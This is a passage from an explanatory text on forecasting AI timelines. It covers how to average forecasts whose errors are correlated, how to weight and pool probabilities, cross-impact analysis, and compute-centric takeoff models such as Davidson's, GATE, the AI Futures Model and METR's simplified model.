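Forecasters who don't know which trend to trust can extend several of them and average the dates. For example, METR's original trend put a time horizon of at least a working year in the second half of 2031, and the capability index of Ho and colleagues put it in October 2028. The average is spring 2030. How much averaging improves on picking one date depends on whether both forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

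The idea of averaging guesses dates back at least to 1906, when the British scientist Francis Galton looked at 787 guesses of an ox's weight from a competition. The middle guess was within nine pounds of the true weight, according to *Forecast combinations*, a review of 50 years of research (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022). Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely cancelled out.

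### The error of an average

Suppose that n forecasts are equally accurate, with a typical error of σ years, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error, which is the square of its typical error, is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) ÷ n

Suppose four forecasts each have a typical error of 8 years. If their errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), the error of their average has a variance of 64 ÷ 4 = 16, so its typical size is 4 years. If ρ is 0.7 between each pair of forecasts, the variance is 64 × (1 + 3 × 0.7) ÷ 4 = 49.6, and the typical error is about 7 years.

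Each forecast's error has a part that all four forecasts share and a part of its own. With ρ at 0.7, the shared part makes up 70% of the error variance. Averaging doesn't reduce that part, so adding more forecasts soon stops helping.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error, ρ = 0 | Typical error, ρ = 0.3 | Typical error, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 5.7 years | 6.4 years | 7.4 years |
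| 4 | 4 years | 5.5 years | 7.0 years |
| 10 | 2.5 years | 4.9 years | 6.8 years |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |

Correlations this high are common among economists. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, applied the formula to an American survey of professional forecasters that began in 1968. They estimated correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 for forecasts of economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. For the shortest forecasts, averaging five economists reduced the typical error by about 8% for growth and 19% for inflation. Averaging 15 reduced it by only 10% and 22%.

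The formula also assumes that the forecasts are not too early or too late on average, because averaging can't remove a bias they all share.

### Why AI forecasts share errors

Nobody can measure ρ for long-range AI forecasts yet, because most predicted dates are still in the future, but it is probably high. Many forecasts rely on METR's time horizons, so a fault in METR's tasks would affect all of those. A second method adds little if it depends on the same steady growth. Moore's and Wright's laws both do, and their errors were similar in size and direction. Forecasters also share assumptions, such as a continued supply of advanced chips. If a war cut off that supply, nearly all dates based on recent trends would turn out too early.

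Forecasters also read one another's work and react to the same news. Sarma and colleagues note that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they consider this agreement a stronger signal than a change in one method alone. It is somewhat stronger, but the people behind all three had seen the same new AI models, so the three shifts aren't independent confirmations.

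Shared information causes another problem, which Clive Granger, a British economist, described in 1989. Suppose public evidence points to 2040, and each of four forecasters also knows one different fact that justifies moving the date two years earlier. All four say 2038, and so does their average. But someone who knew all four facts would say 2032. The average counts the public evidence in full and each private fact at only a quarter of its value. Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, gives the correction, which is to multiply the average by the number of forecasters and subtract the public forecast once for each forecaster but one:

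4 × 2038 − 3 × 2040 = 2032

This correction works only if the four facts are separate. If all the forecasters had heard the same rumour, 2038 would be right and the correction would make the forecast six years too early. Forecasters therefore need to share their reasons as well as their dates to benefit from one another's evidence.

### Unequal weights

It seems wasteful to give a good forecast and a poor one the same weight. Granger (2001) recalled that a simple average of two forecasts had outperformed both, which led him and J. M. Bates to ask whether a weighted average would do better still. Their 1969 paper, *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested the idea on forecasts of airline passenger numbers. If the two forecasts have typical errors σ1 and σ2, the best weight for the first is:

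w = (σ2² − ρσ1σ2) ÷ (σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2)

The second forecast gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The table applies the formula to forecasts with typical errors of 6 and 10 years.

| Correlation | Best weight for the better forecast | Typical error with best weights | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 5.1 years | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 92% | 6.0 years | 7.0 years |
| 0.7 | 112% | 5.9 years | 7.4 years |

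At a correlation of 0.7, the worse forecast gets a weight of −12%. If the worse forecast gives a later date than the better one, the combined date is earlier than both.

Bates and Granger also combined two curves fitted to the same data, the output of British gas, electricity and water suppliers. A straight line had a total squared error of 263.3 over 16 years, and an exponential had 84.4. Averaging the two with a weight of 16% on the line reduced the total to 78.8, because the exponential was usually too high in years when the line was too low. Equal weights would have given about 110, worse than the exponential alone.

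The exponential's forecasts were too high on average. Clements points out that correcting each one by the average of its past errors worked better than combining it with the line, and brought the exponential's total down to 77.0. Combining two forecasts can therefore compensate for a fault that is better fixed directly. The 16% weight also came from the full set of errors, which nobody could have known in advance.

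In practice, equal weights often do as well as calculated ones, or better. Researchers call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. The usual explanation is that forecasters have to estimate the errors and their correlation from a short record, and the calculated weights are sensitive to those estimates. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 turns a positive weight negative. Equal weights need no estimates, and they are optimal when all the forecasts are equally accurate and equally correlated. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), a review of more than 200 publications, reports that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and that ignoring the correlations when calculating weights is usually better.

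However, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five ways of estimating weights and found two that beat the simple average. Such methods require a record of past errors, though, which forecasters don't have for dates decades away. Equal weights are then a sensible starting point, provided the forecasts are of similar quality. If one forecast has a typical error of 6 years, averaging it equally with a second helps as long as their errors are independent and the second's typical error is below about 10 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, that limit falls to 7 years.

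### Combining probabilities

A careful forecast gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. The simplest way to combine such forecasts is to average the probabilities. The main alternative is to average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses two experts who give an event probabilities of 1% and 10%. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, and averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If the first expert says 0.01% instead of 1%, the average probability barely changes, to 5.0%, but averaging the log odds now gives 0.3%. Averaging log odds therefore gives a very confident forecaster a lot of influence, and a single forecast of 0% makes the result 0% regardless of the other forecasts.

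The difference is larger for predicted dates. Suppose forecaster A expects an event around 2030 and forecaster B around 2050, each with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of five years.

| Event has happened by | A | B | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 0.003% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 2035 | 84% | 0.1% | 42% | 8% |
| 2040 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
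| 2045 | 99.9% | 16% | 58% | 92% |
| 2050 | 99.997% | 50% | 75% | 99.4% |

Both methods give a median of 2040. But averaging the probabilities keeps the two original peaks and leaves a 25% chance that the event happens by 2030. Averaging the log-odds produces a single peak around 2040 and almost rules out both 2030 and dates after 2050. It puts about 45% of the probability between 2038 and 2042, where A and B each put less than 5%.

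Averaging probabilities is right if exactly one of the forecasts is correct and nobody knows which. Cotra combined her biological anchors this way because they were competing guesses. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when forecasters have different evidence about the same question and none of them is badly overconfident. On about 850 Metaculus questions, averaging log-odds did slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.116 compared with 0.122 for averaging probabilities. Both figures come from giving recent forecasts more weight, which made a bigger difference than the choice of method. Without that weighting, the errors were 0.130 for log-odds and 0.138 for probabilities.

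### Evidence that averaging helps

Clemen calls the results of two decades of research "virtually unanimous" in showing that combining forecasts improves accuracy. He set out to catalogue the research rather than criticize it, and researchers may have been less likely to publish failures. Forecasting competitions are better evidence because the organizers compare many methods on the same data.

Spyros Makridakis's first forecasting competition used 1,001 data series, mostly from economics and business. A simple average of several methods beat the individual methods. In his fourth competition, with 100,000 series, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data. Wang and colleagues report that the method in second place overall learned from the whole collection how to weight nine standard methods for each series. So learned weights can work well when there are thousands of past outcomes.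 The forecasts in these competitions extended at most six years ahead, and most of the series changed far more slowly than AI indicators do.

There is much less evidence for technology. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2010), in *Combining forecasts for technology forecasting and decision making*, combined three methods to forecast the third generation of mobile phone networks. They conclude that combining methods generally gives better forecasts than using a single one, but they studied only one industry. They also acknowledge that most quantitative methods can't predict sudden breakthroughs. If every forecast misses a breakthrough, such as reasoning models, their average will miss it too.

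An average doesn't usually beat the best individual forecaster. In the American survey of economists, the average beat every participant in less than 2% of cases. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 AI models ranked business ventures before anyone knew the outcomes. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, and the average of all 20 models had a lower one. Combining the best model with another strong one raised the correlation to 0.77, a gain that could be due to chance. Averaging can still help, because forecasters rarely know in advance who will be best.

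Averaging also helps when one AI system makes several forecasts of the same event. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a large improvement from this, most of it from the first handful of forecasts. Averaging reduces random variation between attempts but not mistakes the system makes every time. Using different systems might remove some of those mistakes. However, *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research showing that the forecasts of leading models can be highly correlated, so combining the most accurate models is not always best.

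Crowd forecasts of AI progress succeeded on FrontierMath in 2025 but failed on MATH in 2022. Larger crowds don't fix this inconsistency. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for the arrival of general AI, under definitions like those on Metaculus, went from about 50 years away to about five. Unless the technology's prospects changed that much, either the old forecasts were decades too late or the new ones are far too early.

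### An average date for no particular event

Averaging makes sense only if the forecasts are about the same event. The survey dates are 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Their average, about 2081, isn't a forecast of either event. Averaging is also wrong when a target needs several abilities at once. In the technician example, the average wait for the three abilities is 29 months, but AI can't do the whole job until it can drive, which takes 45 months.

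The usual reply is that forecasters should first agree on a target and then use each trend to predict it. Lifland and colleagues did this when they used several indicators to forecast a superhuman AI researcher. If one forecast is for an earlier stage, adding the estimated delay between the two stages makes the dates comparable, but that delay may be more uncertain than anything else in the calculation. If so, it can be better to leave the forecast out than to convert it.

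### An average that hides two scenarios

Even when the target is the same, the average can fall on a date that nobody expects. In the example with A and B, a government that prepares for the average date, 2040, will be ten years late if A is right and ten years early if B is right. If being late is much worse than being early, it should prepare for 2030.

Defenders of averaging reply that 2040 is still the best single guess if the penalty for an error grows with its square. They also point out that forecasters can publish the whole distribution, and that averaging the probabilities keeps both scenarios visible. This answers the objection as long as readers see more than the median. Sarma and colleagues go further and recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to plan for rather than as dates to plan around. They also want to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values, and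 an average discards that information. If A expects AI to speed up its own development and B doesn't, new measurements of that effect should shift weight from one forecast to the other, but a forecaster who kept only the average couldn't make that adjustment.

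## Modelling how trends affect one another

Averaging combines forecasts of the same event, but progress in one field can also change the odds of an event in another. For example, a cheap robot hand that could hold a wet glass would make household robots much more likely. Some forecasters model these effects before they calculate a probability or a date.

### Cross-impact analysis

In 1966 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer built a game called *Future* around this idea, and the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away thousands of copies for its 100th anniversary. Each card listed a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the event changed the probabilities of others.

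Researchers later moved the game to a computer and called the method cross-impact analysis. Gordon (1994) explains in *Cross-Impact Method* that researchers first list the events, usually 10 to 40, and ask experts how likely each one is by a given year. For every pair, they then ask how likely the second event would be if the first happened.

Suppose experts give cheap, dexterous robot hands a probability of 0.4. They think household robots have a probability of 0.5 of becoming common if the hands exist, and 0.05 if they don't. The overall probability of common household robots is then:

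0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

If a company demonstrates a promising hand and the experts raise the probability of the hands to 0.8, the probability of the robots rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41. Each ten-point increase in the first probability adds 4.5 points to the second, because the experts' two conditional probabilities are 45 points apart. That gap is itself a guess, and if the hands raised the chance of robots only to 0.3, the same news would raise the overall probability of robots from 0.15 to 0.25.

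Experts often give probabilities that can't all be true. If they give the hands a probability of 0.4 and the robots 0.23 overall, the probability of the robots given the hands can't be more than 0.23 ÷ 0.4, or 0.575. An answer of 0.7 would make the probability of getting both 0.28, which is more than the robots' overall probability. There can also be a lower limit. In Gordon's example, two events have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, so both must happen in at least 10 of 100 imagined futures. The first event therefore has a probability of at least 0.17 if the second happens. When their answers fall outside these limits, the experts have to decide which ones to change, and Gordon considers what they learn from this one of the method's main benefits.

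With many events, a computer simulates the outcome. It picks an event at random and draws a number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the number is below its probability. The computer then adjusts the odds of the other events and picks the next one, until it has gone through them all. After many such rounds, the share of rounds in which an event happened is its new probability.

The random order can distort the result. In Gordon's chemical industry example, the experts said that government intervention would raise the probability of declining returns on research from 20% to 40%. When he made the intervention certain, the simulation gave only 29%, probably because about half the rounds settled the research outcome before reaching the intervention. In the robot example, the same procedure would give about 0.32 after the good news instead of 0.41. Testing causes before their effects avoids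 this error, but it requires the experts to say which events are causes.

The method also takes a lot of work, since ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and 40 require 1,560. Gordon warns that experts may tire before they finish. He also says it is unproved that people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones. If they don't, their errors spread through the calculation to every connected event.

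### Adjusting a trend for possible events

Cross-impact analysis gives the probability of an event by a certain year, but AI forecasters usually work with a curve. In the 1970s, Gordon's consulting firm, The Futures Group, developed a method for curves called trend impact analysis. The forecaster first extends the trend as if nothing unusual will happen. Experts then list events that could change it and estimate the probability of each, the size of its effect and how long the effect takes to appear.

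Suppose AI has a time horizon of one hour that doubles every four months. If this trend continues, the horizon will reach 64 hours after two years. Suppose experts also see a 20% chance that a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips after one year, which would lengthen the doubling time to eight months. The horizon would then be 8 hours at the end of the first year and 23 hours at the end of the second. Averaging the two outcomes on a logarithmic scale, weighted by their probabilities, gives a two-year forecast of 52 hours.

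The adjustment is small because the war is unlikely, and 52 hours isn't the expected result with or without a war. It is more useful to know that a chip shortage would cut the two-year forecast by almost two thirds. A forecaster can also see which assumption to revise if the risk of war changes, which a single fitted curve doesn't show.

### Probabilities for whole scenarios

Many targets depend on a combination of events, so a planner may want the probability of a whole scenario. A study with 11 uncertain factors, each with three possible outcomes, has 177,147 scenarios. Experts can't judge them one by one, and a simulation would have to run for a very long time to estimate how likely the rare ones are.

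Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, calculate all the probabilities directly. They ask how many times as likely one outcome becomes if another is known to occur. In the robot example, the hands make household robots 2.2 times as likely (0.5 ÷ 0.23). The ratio is the same in reverse. If household robots became common, the probability of the hands would rise from 0.4 to 0.87, also 2.2 times. This symmetry halves the number of questions.

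Their method also accepts answers that contradict one another. In an example about the electricity supply of an imaginary island, reasonable-looking estimates produced probabilities that added up to 1.014 instead of 1. The computer searches for the consistent set of probabilities that best fits the estimates, and identifies the estimates that fit worst so the experts can reconsider them.

Judgments about pairs of factors still leave many joint probabilities undetermined. With 11 factors, experts would give at most 495 multipliers to determine 177,147 probabilities. Suppose three abilities each have a 50% chance of being ready by 2030, and experts judge every pair to be independent. The chance that all three are ready could still be anything from 0 to 25%. It is 25% if the third ability arrives only when the other two both arrive or both fail, and 0 if it arrives only when exactly one of them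 does. Roponen and Salo's software starts its search from equal probabilities and ends up fairly close to them, which is sensible when nobody knows better. But a job that needs all three abilities can't be done until all three are ready, and the software's estimate of that chance depends largely on its starting point.

When applied to 3D printing in the Finnish Defence Forces, the method helped planners explore possible futures. That shows it is practical for a real organization, but it doesn't test whether the probabilities were right.

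### Predicting new combinations from patents

All these methods depend on someone thinking of the right events and connections. Researchers can also search patents for connections that experts might miss. *A novel three-step approach to forecast firm-specific technology convergence opportunity* (Gu, Chen and Wu, 2026) uses "technology convergence" to mean the merging of previously independent technologies into new ones, as when phones absorbed cameras and internet access. Researchers look for early signs of convergence in patents' citations and classification codes, in the network of links between fields, and in the patents' text.

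Zhang and Yan, in *Technology Convergence Prediction From a Timeliness Perspective*, tested this approach on 23,792 American patents for electric and other new energy vehicles. Software sorted the text into 507 topics and linked two topics whenever they appeared in the same patent. Zhang and Yan trained a neural network on the patents from 2012 to 2021, then used it to score pairs of topics that had never appeared together. They checked the scores against patents from 2022 and 2023.

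Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a pair of topics that became linked had a higher score than a pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. The best network reached 0.80 when it took account of how central each topic was to a patent and how recent the patent was, compared with 0.71 when it only counted how often topics appeared together. The extra information helped two other types of network much less, and they scored 0.72 and 0.67. The 0.80 slightly overstates the accuracy, because it is the best of several results on the same test data.

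An AUC of 0.80 is less useful in practice than it sounds, because Zhang and Yan's test contained equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, while real new links may be rare. A model with this AUC might flag 70% of the pairs that will become linked and 25% of those that won't. On a balanced test, about three quarters of the flagged pairs would be right. If only one pair in 100 becomes linked, fewer than 3% would be right. That is still almost three times the share from picking pairs at random, so the model could help a company decide what to investigate.

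These models forecast whether two technologies will appear in the same patent, which is little guide to how well the combination will work. For example, a patent that mentions both robot hands and language models doesn't show whether the robot can wash dishes. In a case study of a Chinese car-parts maker, Gu and colleagues try to go further by having a language model rate each combination on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. The ratings agreed well with scores calculated by formula, but the study didn't compare either with the later success or failure of products. Gu and colleagues also point out that new technologies have few links to analyse, so forecasters have the least network data on the technologies for which they need it most.

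### Davidson's compute-centric model

The best-developed models of interacting trends in AI concern AI's effect on its own development. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, added this effect to Cotra's biological anchors. His model multiplies three trends:

effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

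In his central scenario, AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, when effective compute reaches 10^32 operations, and all of them at 10^36. Between these points, AI does a growing share of the research that improves software and chips. It also makes the economy grow faster, which leaves more money for training. Software, chips and training budgets then all grow faster, so effective compute reaches 10^36 sooner.

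The distance is a factor of 10,000, or four powers of ten. Davidson first estimated that human effort alone would cover about half a power of ten per year, so the full distance would take eight years. A more careful estimate with additional bottlenecks gave 12 years. When he included help from AI, the estimate fell to five years. The help can be large because, in his formula, very fast AI work partly makes up for scarce human work. If AI does half the tasks, output rises between twofold and eightfold.

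The feedback also changes how much the threshold matters. The table compares dates for AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Operations needed to train it with 2020 methods | Cotra's method | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 2062 | 2050 |

A millionfold difference in the compute requirement moves the date by 19 years in Cotra's method and by 12 in Davidson's. The shift is smaller in Davidson's because a higher requirement leaves more time for weaker AI to speed up research. For the same reason, the date comes earlier if the first 20% of tasks is easier to automate, even if full automation is as hard as before. A forecaster who only extended the three trends would miss this effect.

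The requirement is still the most important input. In 10,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs, the median date was 2043, but it moved to about 2034 when Davidson lowered the typical requirement from 10^36 to 10^31. He also ranks the inputs by how much they affect the speed of going from 20% of tasks to all of them. The requirement ranks first and the distance between the two points second, followed by the penalty for adding more researchers to the same problem and the returns to software research.

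Like Cotra, Davidson was far too cautious about software progress. He assumed that efficiency initially doubles every two and a half years, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a doubling every four to five months. He noted that a faster rate would bring the date forward by two to five years. With newer figures for compute and algorithms, his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

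### GATE

Davidson sets the growth of investment by hand and describes these assumptions as "hacky". In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), investment depends on what AI earns. The model has three parts. The first converts spending on chips and research into effective compute. The second uses that compute to determine the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them. The third calculates how much the economy produces, and part of that output pays for more compute.

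In the GATE model, an imaginary planner chooses how much the world consumes and invests each year to maximise the total benefit from consumption over time. The model's projections include world output, the size of the largest training run and the share of tasks automated. With its median settings, GATE projects that AI able to do almost everything will arrive in 2034.

As in Davidson's model, the speed of automation depends mainly on how much more compute the hardest tasks need than the easier ones. The larger the difference, the longer AI takes to go from being useful to doing most work. The date of full automation also depends on how much compute it requires and how costly it is to build chip factories quickly.

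The planner knows in advance how much automation each investment will bring, which real investors don't. This probably makes investment too fast, though an optional setting replaces the planner's knowledge with beliefs that change as results come in. GATE also leaves out the supply of training data, which is another reason its dates may be too early. But it also leaves out any help AI gives to research outside AI, which could make its economic forecasts too low.

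GATE's largest simplification for studying uneven progress is that tasks differ only in the compute needed to automate them. It does not distinguish office work from physical work. If robots lag because practice is slow or data are scarce, GATE can represent this only by assigning their tasks a higher compute requirement. The modelled lag would then shrink as compute grew, even if no one had collected the data.

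### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's current model, first published in December 2025, uses METR's time horizon instead of comparisons with the brain. Its inputs include how fast a leading company's computing power and research staff grow, and how fast the time horizon rises with effective compute. The first part estimates when AI can replace all of a company's programmers. The second adds AI's research taste, and the third models progress after AI has also replaced the researchers.

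AI progress feeds back on itself through experiments. Better AI writes code faster and chooses better experiments, which improves software efficiency and leads to better AI. But experiments also need computing power, so automatic coding helps less and less once that is the bottleneck.

One of the model's 33 parameters can outweigh most of the others. It determines whether each doubling of the time horizon requires more or less progress than the one before. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this parameter alone can move the predicted date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

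A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose automated coding is 12 doublings away in November 2026 and the next doubling takes four months.

| Each later doubling takes | Wait for 12 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 29 months | spring 2029 |
| The same time | 48 months | November 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | 86 months | about the start of 2034 |

The AI Futures Model measures the difficulty of each doubling by the effective compute it requires rather than the time it takes, so its exact figures differ. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, its forecast for automated coding was 2029. When he assumed that every doubling was equally hard, the date moved to 2034. When he also used the faster trend of recent years, it moved forward to 2030.

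### METR's simplified model

Thomas Kwa of METR considered the time horizon too poorly defined to settle that parameter, so he left it out. His alternative has eight parameters and took about 15 hours to build and write up. It consists of two equations:

yearly gain in software efficiency = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

In the first equation, S is software efficiency, L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI does half of all the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra compute help, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

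The second equation completes the feedback loop by using an S-shaped function, σ, to turn effective compute, C × S, into the share of tasks that is automated. This share approaches 100% without reaching it. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly progress in AI turns into automation.

Kwa treated the growth of compute (C) and staff numbers (L) as inputs to the model. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and then more slowly, while staff numbers double every year until 2029. He assumed that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year in January 2026, when AI could do between a quarter and half of research tasks. The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032.

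The date depends most on v and β. The table shows the effect of v across METR's range for 1/v, where a higher value means slower automation. It assumes that AI does half the tasks now and that effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5).

| 1/v | Growth in effective compute needed to go from 50% to 99% | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | about 1,000-fold | 2.7 years |
| 3 | about a millionfold | 5.4 years |
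| 4.2 | about 240 millionfold | 7.5 years |

This leaves out AI's contribution to research, which shortens the wait. It also leaves out the slowdown in compute and the growing difficulty of improvements, which lengthen it. The starting share matters less, since beginning at 25% instead of 50% adds between seven months and just under two years. In the full model, the date moves to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, and raising β to 0.9 gives 2034.

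METR later found that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, which allows a rough check of Kwa's model. At the top of Kwa's range, α is 0.35, so AI that does half of all research tasks makes software progress only 2^0.35, or 1.27, times as fast. To cause 80% of a doubling, AI would have to do about four fifths of the tasks, but Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research from start to finish. Either AI also helps a great deal with tasks it can't finish alone, or labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI caused less of the speed-up than METR thought. The mismatch suggests that α should be re-examined, but it doesn't refute the model, because METR measured capability scores instead of software efficiency.

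### Realism and guesswork

A straight line contains hidden guesses, even though it seems to need far fewer than a model with 33 parameters. Extending METR's trend to 2032 assumes that compute, staff and AI's help with research will together produce the same growth as before. A detailed model lets a forecaster change these assumptions one at a time. For example, it can estimate the effect of a slowdown in chip production in 2029, while the trend line gives the same date with or without one.

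Most of the added numbers, however, come from judgment. Kwa calls his values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking people. Running thousands of simulations shows how the guesses combine, but the resulting probabilities are no more reliable than the input ranges.

The structure of a model can affect its forecast as much as the numbers put into it. Lifland compared the model behind *AI 2027* with the newer AI Futures Model, using his median settings for both. The old model gave January 2027 as the date for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from reducing the estimated effect of AI on research before that point, partly because the old model had a bug and left out diminishing returns. Including the computing power that experiments need added another year. New data contributed less to the shift than these corrections did.

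Kwa found it reassuring that his small model gave results similar to those of the larger AI Futures Model. This shows that the result doesn't depend on the details he removed. But he built his model from the larger one and borrowed many of its assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence that either model's date is right. He also suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. That is a large exception, because much of the disagreement among forecasters is about whether progress will hit a wall.

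Forecasters would normally settle such questions with hindcasts, as Farmer and Lafond did for simple cost trends. Kwa thinks this is probably impossible for his model, because AI did very little AI research before 2025, so the feedback he wanted to test barely existed. Sarma and colleagues report that nobody has independently validated the influential AI forecasting models, and they recommend the kind of hostile scrutiny that climate and economic models receive. *A Review of Technological Forecasting from the Perspective of Complex Systems* finds that, in technological forecasting generally, researchers tend to concentrate on methods and don't systematically check how their predictions turn out.

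Parts of the models can be tested sooner. Better estimates were enough to show that Davidson's rate of software progress was wrong by a factor of about six. To estimate v, METR suggests repeating experiments on how much AI speeds up its users, or giving older models the tasks that people now give newer ones. If one model can do 30% of a company's research tasks and its successor, with ten times the effective compute, can do 50%, then 1/v is about 2.7. A few such comparisons would narrow the range of forecast dates more than adding detail to the equations would.
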